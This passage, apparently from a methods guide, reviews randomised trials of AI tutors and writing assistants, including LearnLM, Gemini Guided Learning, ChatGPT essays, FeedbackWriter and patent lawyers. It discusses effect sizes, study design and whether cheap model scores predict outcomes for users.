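The main outcome was whether children passed the "exit ticket", a short test of the lesson's topic that they must pass before they can move on. They passed in 62 per cent of sessions with tutors without the tool and 66 per cent of sessions with tutors who had it (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 7 points). This comparison includes sessions where tutors had the tool but didn't use it. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 points in sessions where the tutor used the tool, which implies that tutors used it in fewer than a third of their sessions.

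The tool helped weaker tutors most, and the gains shrank as tutors' ratings and experience rose. It raised the pass rate from 56 to 65 per cent for students of the tutors rated lowest before the study, and from 61 to 68 per cent for students of the least experienced tutors. A company with a stable, experienced staff should therefore expect a gain of less than 4 percentage points.

The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year. Wang and colleagues compare this with coaching programmes for teachers, which cost at least $4,800 per teacher. The tool is cheap to try, but the trial didn't include a coached group, so it doesn't show whether the tool can replace coaching.

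To see how the tool changed teaching, the researchers trained software to classify the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool asked children to explain their thinking about 10 per cent more often, and tutors without it gave about 10 per cent more generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" Both differences match what teaching experts recommend, but they are small. Requests for an explanation made up only 3 per cent of tutors' messages, so a 10 per cent increase is about one extra request in every six sessions. That alone seems unlikely to have raised the pass rate by 4 points. The suggestions may also have improved the wording of tutors' explanations, which this classification doesn't measure. Several tutors said in interviews that the tool was good at phrasing explanations, although its language was sometimes too advanced for the children.

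#### The missing end-of-year result

Wang and colleagues first preregistered the end-of-year maths test as their outcome, then replaced it with the exit ticket. They found no significant effect on the maths test, but the trial had little chance of detecting one because FEV's system matched each child to whichever tutor was free, so most children had some sessions with the tool and some without. The researchers explain the change openly, and the exit ticket was a sensible replacement, but a result on it is weaker evidence than a result on the original outcome.

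They also use the relation between exit tickets and test scores to estimate that a full year with the tool might raise end-of-year test scores by 0.024 SD. By the formula in the previous section, a trial would need about 27,000 children per group to detect an effect that small. At $20 per tutor, the tool might still be worth paying for, but the estimated gain in maths is small.

The trial therefore supports buying this tool for inexperienced tutors if the aim is to help children pass more lesson tests. It doesn't show how children would do if an AI tutored them directly, because a human tutor chose every message. It also doesn't show whether tutors would keep their better habits after losing the tool, which Wang and colleagues plan to study.

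### AI messages that a human tutor checks

In a British trial the AI wrote the messages, but a teacher still approved each one. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, report on 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, and Eedi is a maths platform with short multiple-choice units. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform provided one of three kinds of help:

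- a hint written in advance for that particular wrong answer
- a chat with a human tutor
- a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

Each student was randomly assigned to get either hints or chats for the whole trial. The 74 students who got chats were also randomly assigned a kind of tutor for each session. The student then retried the question, tried another on the same topic if necessary, and moved on to the next unit.

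| | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same question at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Gets any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Gets the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The second attempt is weak evidence of learning, since a student who has just discussed a question for several minutes should be able to pick the right option. The student's first answer in the next unit is the best test here because the topic is new and the student has not yet had help with it. But this test still comes early, and the topics in a sequence build on each other, so the new question may draw directly on what the student has just discussed.

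On that question, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after one with a human tutor. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true difference under the statistical model, runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. LearnLM may therefore have no advantage, but a deficit of more than 2 points is unlikely. A school that would accept a loss of 2 points to save money could treat supervised LearnLM as no worse than a human tutor.

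That conclusion applies only to a supervised tutor. Seventeen qualified teachers checked the messages and revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They left 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors, but they still edited about one draft in four. At that rate, if a conversation has five messages and edits are independent, about three conversations in four include at least one edit.

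The edits also corrected LearnLM's pacing, which could have affected learning. Pacing was the most common reason for a change, in 44 per cent of cases, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had understood the point or run out of patience. Teachers said that some students "got frustrated" and lost interest. Without supervision, those students might have closed the chat and missed the rest of the tutoring. The trial had no group with unsupervised LearnLM, so it is not known how much of the 66.2 per cent depended on the teachers.

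The trial also can't show the effect of using LearnLM for a term. The same students alternated between the two kinds of tutor, which makes the comparison more precise but mixes the tutors' longer-term effects. Some teachers said they had picked up new questions from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own sessions, the trial understates LearnLM's advantage. The LearnLM team suggests giving each student one kind of support for several months and ending with an external exam. It also warns against applying the result to subjects such as history, where questions rarely have one right answer and a known set of misconceptions.

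### A larger trial in Sierra Leone

A later trial had many more students and no teacher checking the AI's messages. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a test of Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini app that asks questions and gives step-by-step support. The trial ran in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the maths classes to use Guided Learning and the rest to continue as usual, with 24 classes in each group overall.

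Teachers in the Gemini classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. They planned each lesson and wrote the prompts that students typed first. In class, they introduced the topic, set students to work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training. The Gemini lessons replaced ordinary maths lessons, so extra teaching time doesn't explain the result.

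An independent organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests. Half the questions covered the topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered broader or earlier material. Among the 1,423 students who took both the first and final tests, those in Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

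The interval is wide for a trial of this size because there were only 48 classes. The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Comparing the estimate with Medly's 0.33 SD would not be very informative, because the Medly test covered only one topic.

Use was unusually high, with 69 per cent of students reaching the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Students' attempts to get the answer from Gemini made up only about 5 per cent of the conversation, and only 2 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, as classified by another Gemini model. In the Turkish practice sessions with GPT Base, by contrast, the most common message was a request for the answer.

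Students who were already good at maths gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD on the first test. If that relation is linear, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD from the Gemini lessons, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The average effect therefore probably overstates how much the lessons would help a school's weakest students. Google suspects that reading ability, motivation and familiarity with computers held some students back.

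The gain is the combined effect of AI, devices, pair work and planned lessons. A group that had the same lesson structure with worksheets would have shown how much Gemini itself contributed. Google similarly describes the teachers' work as essential and rejects the idea that the trial tested a technological fix. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well Guided Learning works for a student who uses it alone at home.

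The trial comes close to supporting the claim about ordinary deployment. Teachers wrote their own lessons, and nobody coached them after the first day. But each school also had a field worker who charged the devices and fixed faults, and most schools wouldn't have one. Gemini changed from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro after six weeks, as it would in normal use. The result is an average over both models, so it can't show whether the newer one taught better.

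The trial doesn't show whether the gain lasted. Lessons ended on 5 December, and the researchers finished collecting data on 10 December, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the plans and results of their trials. The registry also lists a similarly designed trial of Guided Learning in India, with students aged 13 to 15. That trial should show whether the result holds in another country, but it is also eight or nine weeks long.

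### Why results differ so much

Contractor and Reyes collected experiments from 2023 to 2026 in which some students had AI while learning, others had none, and everyone took a test unaided. They found 24 estimates in 14 studies, including the Turkish and Sierra Leonean trials. The average effect was 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

So AI has helped students learn more often than it has harmed them, at least in published experiments. The interval is for the average effect, so a school that tries a particular tutor could get a result well outside it. Individual estimates range from −0.19 SD, for GPT Base, to 0.86 SD. Grouping the studies by size shows which ones produced the large effects.

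| Students in the study | Studies | Estimates | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 7 | 10 | −0.07 SD | 0.86 SD |
| 200 to 500 | 3 | 7 | −0.07 SD | 0.34 SD |
| Over 500 | 4 | 7 | −0.19 SD | 0.26 SD |

All six estimates of 0.40 SD or more come from studies with fewer than 200 students. Small studies vary more by chance, but chance should also produce some large negative effects, and there are none. Researchers may have been less likely to publish those. Small studies also reach statistical significance only when the difference is large, so the significant gains they report tend to be big. If selective publication explains the pattern, the true average is below 0.19 SD. AI may instead work better for the kinds of learners in the small studies, since four of the seven taught medical or dental students. In either case, a secondary school should give more weight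 to the larger trials.

#### The comparison group

In the Eedi trial, LearnLM's success rate was 5.5 points higher than a human tutor's and 10 points higher than a written hint's. Either difference could be reported as "the effect of AI tutoring". Contractor and Reyes left this trial out of their average because they wanted comparisons with no AI and no special substitute. They left out an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) for the same reason, since it compared an AI tutor with active lessons in a university physics course.

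In some trials, both groups use the AI. In the Taiwanese programming trial mentioned earlier, which found a gain of 0.15 SD, every student used the same chatbot. As Chung explains in the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, the groups differed only in the order of their practice problems. The result is good evidence for adapting that order to each student, but it doesn't show whether students learned more with the chatbot than they would have without one.

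#### Study time

An AI tutor can change both how much students learn per hour and how many hours they study. Suppose students learn 10 per cent more per hour with the tutor, but finish their homework sooner and study 20 per cent less. They would then learn 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as much as they would have without it. A trial that fixes the study time would correctly show a benefit, and a trial that lets students stop when they like would correctly show a loss.

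Something like this may have happened in a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026). Contractor and Reyes report that AI lowered exam scores mainly among students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other students scored the same as them. The students chose their own pace, so the fast finishers may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about the subject. Franco and colleagues (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that students who learned Esperanto with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those without it and did no better on the exam.

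Contractor and Reyes held study time roughly constant in their own experiment with undergraduates (covered in the next section) and found a gain. Their result is useful to a teacher who runs timed sessions in class. For homework, a school needs a trial that lets students choose how long to study and records that time.

#### Steering students away from copying

Six experiments randomly varied how students used the same AI. Some changed the tutor's instructions, as in GPT Tutor, and others gave students advice or an extra task. In four of the six, steering students to do the thinking themselves raised their later scores. The table also gives the effects compared with a group without AI, where Contractor and Reyes report them.

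| Experiment | Steering | Plain AI against no AI | Steered AI against no AI | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor withholds answers | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | Structured series of prompts | 0.09 SD | 0.86 SD | 0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | Written guidance | – | – | 0.22 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Students must take notes | – | – | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |
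| Bassner and colleagues | Tutor gives step-by-step support | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD | None detected |
| Franco and colleagues | Written guidance | 0.04 SD | −0.12 SD | None detected |

Four out of six is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The largest gain comes from a study by Hou and colleagues, which had only 95 students in three groups. Written guidance improved learning in one experiment but not in another, even though it stopped some students in the second from pasting questions into ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore change how students use an AI without changing what they learn.

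Making students wait for help is not always better either. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave Berlin university students an AI tutor while they read an economics textbook. Students who could use it from the start scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than students with only the book. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using it scored 0.13 SD higher than the book-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a reason to test each restriction separately, because a rule that prevents copying may also delay a useful explanation.

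Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who asked the AI for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than people who asked it for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, so part of that gap may have existed beforehand.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its new tutoring mode teaches better than its old chatbot even if students would learn just as much from a textbook. Of the four experiments that reported results for a group without AI, only the one by Hou and colleagues found a clear gain from steered AI over no AI. A school choosing between a plain chatbot and a tutoring mode should therefore compare both with classes that use neither.

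## Measuring whether a writing assistant helps the writer

An AI tutor's main purpose is to help students learn, but people use writing assistants for several purposes, so a trial of a writing assistant has more outcomes to measure.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the document | Graders mark the finished text without knowing who used the tool | Treating a better text as proof of a better writer |
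| Time | Record the time until the document is good enough to use | Leaving out the time other people spend checking it |
| The writer's later unaided ability | The writer produces a new text without the tool, weeks later | Setting the same topic again |
| Variety across writers | Compare texts that different people wrote for the same task | Judging each text separately |

Some of the four can improve while others stay the same or get worse. For example, a tool that drafts cover letters might give an applicant a better letter in half the time. But the applicant may be no better at writing the next one alone, and an employer who receives fifty such letters may find that they all sound the same.

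### Quality and time

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran the best-known early experiment on speed and quality. Professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks finished 40 per cent faster, and independent reviewers rated their work 18 per cent higher, according to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). Contractor and Reyes add that ChatGPT increased enjoyment of the work by 0.47 standard deviations.

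Percentage gains in ratings are hard to interpret because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A rise from 4 to 4.72 on a scale of 1 to 7 is an increase of 18 per cent. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, the same improvement, from 3 to 3.72, would be 24 per cent. Later studies report effects in SDs, which don't have this problem, so they are easier to compare with each other than with this figure.

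Later experiments have not always found gains in both speed and quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster on all the tasks, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. In a trial of AI-suggested feedback on essays (described below), the AI improved quality but saved its users no time.

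The results are mixed partly because people can use the same help either to finish sooner or to do better work. Suppose a tool gets writers to an acceptable report in 40 minutes instead of 60. One writer might stop there and save 20 minutes, while another might spend the 20 minutes improving the report. A trial that measured only time or only quality would miss the benefit to one of them. A trial can avoid this by recording both, or by fixing one and measuring the other.

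### An essay with ChatGPT and another a week later

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into computer labs to learn about a technical subject most of them knew little about (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing). All students had the same limit of 35 minutes to study the subject and write an essay of about 500 words. For each time slot, the researchers randomly chose which of two labs would allow AI. Students in that lab got a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, while students in the other lab could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website. Everyone then took a short test without help.

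About a week later, 205 of the students returned. They took another test and had 20 minutes to write a new essay on the same subject, answering a different question without AI or notes. They had not known there would be more tests, and none reported studying for them.

| | Essay with AI allowed | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of access to AI | 0.34 SD | 0.24 SD |
| 95 per cent confidence interval (approximate) | 0.05 to 0.63 | −0.03 to 0.51 |
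| p-value | 0.024 | 0.083 |

The first essay alone would not have shown whether students had learned anything, because a detector classified about 29 per cent of the AI group's text as AI-generated. That share fell to about 1 per cent in the unaided essays, so ChatGPT's prose can't explain the higher marks. The result for the second essay is encouraging but not firm, since its p-value is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The trial had about 100 students per group, but by the formula given earlier, it needed about 270 per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.24 SD.

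The grades for the first essay may also be biased, because Contractor and Reyes averaged the scores of three or four human graders with those of a language model, and model judges can favour AI-generated text. The researchers also checked the results using the human grades alone.

The second essay is a better test of what students remembered about the subject than of how well they write. The largest gain was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD), as one would expect if students knew more about gene editing. Style and clarity also improved, by 0.27 SD, but organisation improved by only 0.15 SD, which could easily be chance. Half an hour with ChatGPT is unlikely to make anyone a much better writer. A test of writing ability would need to use a subject the students had not studied with the AI.

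The time limit also matters. Students in both groups spent about 33 of the 35 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. With AI, students at home might study for less time, as in the homework study in the previous section, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

#### Students who had ChatGPT do the writing

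A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted them by whether the AI did the work, helped the student do it, or both. The table compares each group's essays with those of all students who were not allowed to use AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Essay with AI allowed | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did the work | 7 | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD |
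| It explained or gave feedback | 46 | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD |

Judged only on their first essays, the seven students who handed the work to the AI were well ahead of everyone else. A week later, they came last of the three groups and had no advantage over the students without AI.

This does not show that delegating the essay caused them to learn less. The study randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but the students chose how to use it, and the seven may already have been less interested in the subject. They don't seem to have been weaker students, since their average grades were slightly higher than those of the students without AI, but grades don't measure interest in blockchain. With only seven students, the confidence interval for their unaided essays is also wide, running from about 1.0 SD below the comparison group to 0.7 SD above it.

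The drop from +1.50 to −0.14 does not mean that the students' writing got worse either, because the +1.50 mostly measured ChatGPT's writing. The detector classified 86 per cent of the text in their first essays as AI-generated. A newer model would probably have produced an even better first essay, and the drop would have been larger even if the students had learned just as much. The relevant test is to compare their unaided essays with those of similar students who used the AI differently. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to randomly assign students to a version that writes drafts or one that only explains and comments.

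#### What students expected

At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much access to AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second knowledge test. Students who had not been allowed AI expected it to add 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed AI estimated 3.0 points.

These estimates concern the multiple-choice test, not the essay, but they suggest that surveying staff or students before buying a writing assistant can mislead the buyer, because people who have not used the tool for a task may expect far too much of it. Trying it doesn't always correct their beliefs. The Turkish students and METR's programmers discussed earlier misjudged the effects of AI even after using it for hours.

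### AI suggestions for the person giving feedback

Some writing assistants write nothing for the student. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), the American economics course trial mentioned earlier, tested an AI that advised the teaching assistants who commented on students' essays. Better revisions did not lead to better scores on a later test, but that test did not measure writing.

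The tool, FeedbackWriter, works through the instructor's rubric one item at a time. An item might require the student to point out that a tax costs both buyers and sellers. For each item, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the requirement, and drafts a comment. If something is missing, the comment is supposed to be a hint or a question that doesn't reveal the answer. The box for the final comment starts empty, so nothing reaches the student until the teaching assistant inserts a suggestion or writes something else.

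The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, each responsible for one section. For the first essay, Lu and colleagues randomly assigned teaching assistants and their sections to use FeedbackWriter or the same interface without AI. For the second essay, the two groups swapped. Both groups had the same rubrics and a collection of comments from earlier terms, so FeedbackWriter was compared with well-supported human feedback. Earlier trials of AI feedback on writing often compared it with no feedback or with fixed comments, which are easier to outperform.

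| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per draft, first essay | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per draft, second essay | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Average score of first drafts | 47% | 50% |
| Average score of revised drafts | 69% | 67% |
| Average score on a later economics quiz | 59% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues estimate that the AI suggestions raised the revised drafts' scores by 5 percentage points, after adjusting for the first drafts and for differences between students and between teaching assistants. The revised drafts' scores had an SD of 17 points, so this gain is about 0.29 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Lu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.50, which would move the student to about the 70th percentile. That seems too high, presumably because they divided by the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

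The scoring may also have favoured the AI group. GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same procedure it used to produce the suggestions. If it wrongly marked a point as missing, the student might add a sentence that raised the score without improving the essay. Lu and colleagues reply that students wrote the essays themselves and that the comments did not contain the solutions. They also had an expert check 60 essays against 35 rubric items each, and GPT-4o agreed with 85 per cent of the expert's judgements. This is decent agreement, but a 15 per cent error rate could conceal a bias of a few points if the errors favoured one group. Blind human grading of a few hundred revised drafts from each group would have been stronger evidence.

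The teaching assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it, but wrote nearly twice as many words of feedback. FeedbackWriter might therefore suit a university that wants more detailed feedback from the same staff, but not one that wants to cut grading hours. The trial doesn't show whether students revised better because the comments were better or because there were more of them.

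#### Later tests that don't measure writing

The later test was an optional quiz on the economics in the essays. The adjusted difference between the groups was −0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly −2.0 to 0.7, so any benefit was probably tiny. The adjustment included the quality of the revised draft, which can hide a real effect by removing any learning that came from writing a better revision. Here it removed only about 0.45 points, because the AI raised revision scores by 5 points and each extra point went with 0.09 more points on the quiz.

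Neither result shows whether students wrote better afterwards, since the quiz tested economics. The English course in Japan described earlier had no unaided writing test either. A course with several essays could add one with little extra work. If students write the first draft of each new essay in class, without AI and before getting any comments on it, that draft tests what they learned from the feedback on the previous essay. This comparison requires that the groups not swap before that draft. Swapping afterwards, as Lu and colleagues did, gives everyone a turn with the AI but makes it impossible to measure the effect of using it for a whole term.

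### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use of a writing assistant at work in a three-month randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. A patent application describes an invention and states exactly what the owner will be able to stop others from copying, so a well-written sentence can still be a serious mistake if it claims too much or too little.

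*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes a planned study in which lawyers in the AI group would receive training and then use a specialised drafting tool in their daily work. Shortly after starting, and again three months later, all the lawyers would draft parts of an application from an inventor's notes and correct existing drafts (redlining). Expert raters who didn't know who had used AI would score the work for qualities such as technical accuracy and legal strength.

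Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that lawyers with the tool wrote drafts that were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90 days. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) notes that less experienced lawyers improved more. From these results alone, a firm would have concluded that the tool was most valuable for its junior lawyers.

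After 90 days, all the lawyers did a redlining task without AI. Those who had been using the tool did 0.32 SD better overall, which is evidence against the idea that three months of AI assistance erodes lawyers' skills. But the gain was concentrated among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who did 0.45 SD better than similar lawyers who had not used the tool. Juniors showed no average gain, though Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that they had more strong scores and more weak ones.

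A plausible explanation is that experienced lawyers can tell why a suggestion is good or bad and learn from it, while some juniors accept text they cannot judge. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

The evidence about juniors is much weaker than the headlines suggest. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, seven of them in the group without AI, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). For groups of 17 and 7, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.9 SD either side of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. The split in the juniors' scores is also uncertain, because with seven people the true SD could be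 anywhere from about two thirds of the measured one to more than twice as large. These rough calculations ignore any adjustments for earlier performance, but better statistics would not make the results from a comparison group of seven much more precise.

Three other features of the trial limit its conclusions:

- Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage. If the busiest lawyers dropped out of one group more than the other, the comparison is no longer fair.
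- The unaided task was to review a draft. Reviewing may matter more than drafting in a firm where AI writes the first version, but a lawyer can become a better reviewer without becoming a better writer.
- The AI group was also due to get training in how to use the tool for patent work, and this may have taught the lawyers something about drafting in general.

Google funded the trial, supplied the tool, and was a client of the participating firms. The results give a firm that uses another product reason to test its own juniors without AI after a few months, but it should not use them to predict how those juniors will score.

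#### Law students

Some results for beginners in law are more encouraging. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students who used AI on an early task did better than the other students on a later task without it. The AI helped them combine legal materials in the first task, and the second task was to apply what they had found. As with the Middlebury essays, the AI group may have started the second task with a better understanding of the subject rather than better general skills.

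All the law students then used AI to revise their memos. The weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. AI may well pull everyone towards an average memo, but regression to the mean can produce much the same pattern without it. A memo with an unusually low mark has often been unlucky with its marker, so it will tend to score higher the second time even if the writer changes nothing. An unusually high mark will tend to fall for the opposite reason. Since everyone had AI at this stage, there was no comparison group to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

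### Variety across writers

A writing assistant can improve every document and still make the collection worse, because readers may get the same ideas repeatedly. Suppose 30 students write about whether schools should ban phones, and each picks one of ten main arguments at random. Any two students have a 10 per cent chance of picking the same one. If each student instead uses one of the three strongest arguments, suggested at random by the assistant, that chance rises to 33 per cent. About 145 of the 435 possible pairs of essays would then share a main argument, up from about 44.

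Each essay might get a higher mark than it would have without the tool. Each argument might also be new to the student who used it, so students could truthfully report that the tool made them more creative. Someone would have to compare essays by different writers to see the loss of variety, because it would not show in the marks or the students' reports.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this pattern in an experiment with very short stories. Readers rated stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but these stories were more alike than those by people working alone. Contractor and Reyes cite a brainstorming experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2025) that also found less variety with AI, and a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support agents began to write more alike.

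Contractor and Reyes found no such effect in their own trial. They used software to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar each list was to those of all the other essays that answered the same question under the same conditions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity was 0.788 without AI and about 0.003 higher with it (confidence interval for the difference roughly −0.011 to 0.017). For comparison, essays on the same subject averaged 0.79 if they answered the same question and 0.72 if they answered different ones.

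Contractor and Reyes suggest that the open-ended questions kept AI from making the essays more alike. This doesn't fit well with Doshi and Hauser's result, since a short story is at least as open-ended as an essay on carbon capture. Two other explanations seem more likely.

First, ChatGPT wrote only a minority of the text. If 29 per cent of the essays in the AI group had been entirely AI-written and the rest entirely human, both essays would have been AI-written in only about 8 per cent of pairs (0.29 × 0.29). Suppose those pairs were 0.07 more similar than the others, which is as large as the gap between pairs of essays answering the same question and pairs answering different ones. The average would rise by only about 0.006, well within the confidence interval. The trial therefore suggests that access to AI doesn't make essays much more alike when most students use it for explanations,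 but it provides very little evidence about a class where everyone asks ChatGPT for a draft.

Second, the students had all received the same introductory text. Their essays were even more similar to this text (0.81) than to each other, so there may have been little variety left for ChatGPT to remove. The writers in the story experiment did not start from a shared text like this one.

Marking schemes can make the problem harder to see. The Signal describes a trial at Bocconi University in Milan, in which 1,053 first-year students worked on a business case for 45 minutes. Students without ChatGPT averaged 2.09 on a five-point scale, and access to it raised scores by 0.86 points. Training a different group in causal reasoning made their ideas more diverse but slightly lowered their scores. An evaluator using only the rubric would have judged the training a failure, although a company looking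 for new ideas might have preferred the trained students.

Whether variety matters depends on the purpose. Two customers who ask the same question about a refund should get the same answer, so more similar replies may be an improvement. A magazine editor choosing among story submissions, or a teacher who wants students to develop their own views, has reason to measure variety. An individual writer deciding whether to use the tool has little reason to care, because the writer gets a better story and the loss of variety mostly affects readers.

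### Measuring all four outcomes together

A school could measure all four outcomes of the essay tool in one trial. It would randomly assign classes to use the tool or continue as usual for a term. At the end, every student would write one essay under their group's usual conditions and another in class without AI, on a subject that neither group had studied. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in would mark both essays, and the writing software would record the time spent on the first. If all the students answered the same two questions, the school could also check whether essays in the tool group were more alike than those in the other group.

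Variety requires a different statistical test because it is measured between pairs of essays. Thirty essays by 30 writers produce 435 pairs, and treating each pair as an independent observation would make the result look far more certain than it is. One solution is to randomly reassign the labels "tool" and "no tool" among the classes many times and count how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one.

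If each student wrote two unaided essays, the third outcome would be easier to detect, because marks for a single essay depend heavily on the topic and the day. If one essay has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67. In a trial that assigned students individually, this would cut the number of students needed by a quarter. The number would fall by less if the school assigned whole classes, because extra essays don't reduce the real differences between classes.

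## Checking whether model scores predict outcomes for users

A developer can't run a trial like that for every new version of a tool, so it would help to know whether a score that is easier to obtain, such as teachers' ratings of stored comments, predicts trial results. A score that does is a validated surrogate, and the developer can rely on it between trials.

### How to test a score

1. Choose several systems that differ in quality, including some weak ones.
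2. Score each model by the cheap method.
3. Measure the outcome for people who use each system, preferably in one trial that assigns them by chance.
4. Calculate the correlation between scores and outcomes, counting each system as one point.
5. Estimate how much of the variation is noise.
6. Use the score to predict the results for new systems, then check the predictions with new users.

The sample size in the fourth step is the number of systems. A trial in which 10,000 students use five tutors gives a precise result for each tutor but only five points for the correlation. With so few points, only a very strong correlation is statistically significant. ChatBench's correlations of about 0.45 are across questions, not systems, so they don't show whether systems with higher model scores produce better outcomes for users.

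| Systems tested | Smallest correlation significant at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

Noise makes a real link look weaker. On average, roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcomes)

If a noise-free score correlated perfectly with the true outcomes, but the measured outcomes had a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the score and the measured outcomes would be √0.5, or about 0.71. A low correlation can therefore mean that the score predicts outcomes poorly or that the trial was too small to tell the systems apart.

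### Two early tests

Mollá and Hutchinson (2003) compared two parsers, Link Grammar and Conexor, in *Intrinsic versus Extrinsic Evaluations of Parsing Systems*. They first checked how well each identified grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb, in 500 sentences. Then they put each parser into a program that finds answers to questions in computer manuals.

| | Link Grammar | Conexor |
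|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations: precision | 55% | 75% |
| Grammatical relations: recall | 44% | 60% |
| Answers to questions: precision | 32% | 28% |
| Answers to questions: recall | 16% | 22% |

Conexor's 20-point lead in precision disappeared in answer finding, although it still found more of the right answers. This was partly because the answer-finding program could follow several grammatical links to recover a relation, while the accuracy test counted only the most direct links. Link Grammar can also return every possible analysis of a sentence. When the program used all of them, Link Grammar's precision rose to 41 per cent and its recall to 21 per cent, making it slightly better overall than Conexor.

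Mollá and Hutchinson concluded that intrinsic evaluations are of very limited value, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two parsers and 26 questions, with no human users. Intrinsic and extrinsic measures can also agree. Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, compared two versions of the component that words a system's replies and found significant differences on both kinds of measure. Neither comparison can show how often intrinsic scores predict outcomes for users.

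In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, Belz and Gatt (2008) tested 15 systems that described one item in a set of pictures of furniture or people so that a reader could pick it out. They used eight measures of how closely the descriptions resembled ones that people had written. Thirty participants read the descriptions and clicked on the matching pictures. Of the 24 correlations between the eight measures and reading time, identification time and errors, only one was significant, and it linked better scores to a worse outcome. Descriptions from systems that scored better on NIST, an automatic measure of overlap with human text, took longer to read (a correlation of 0.54).

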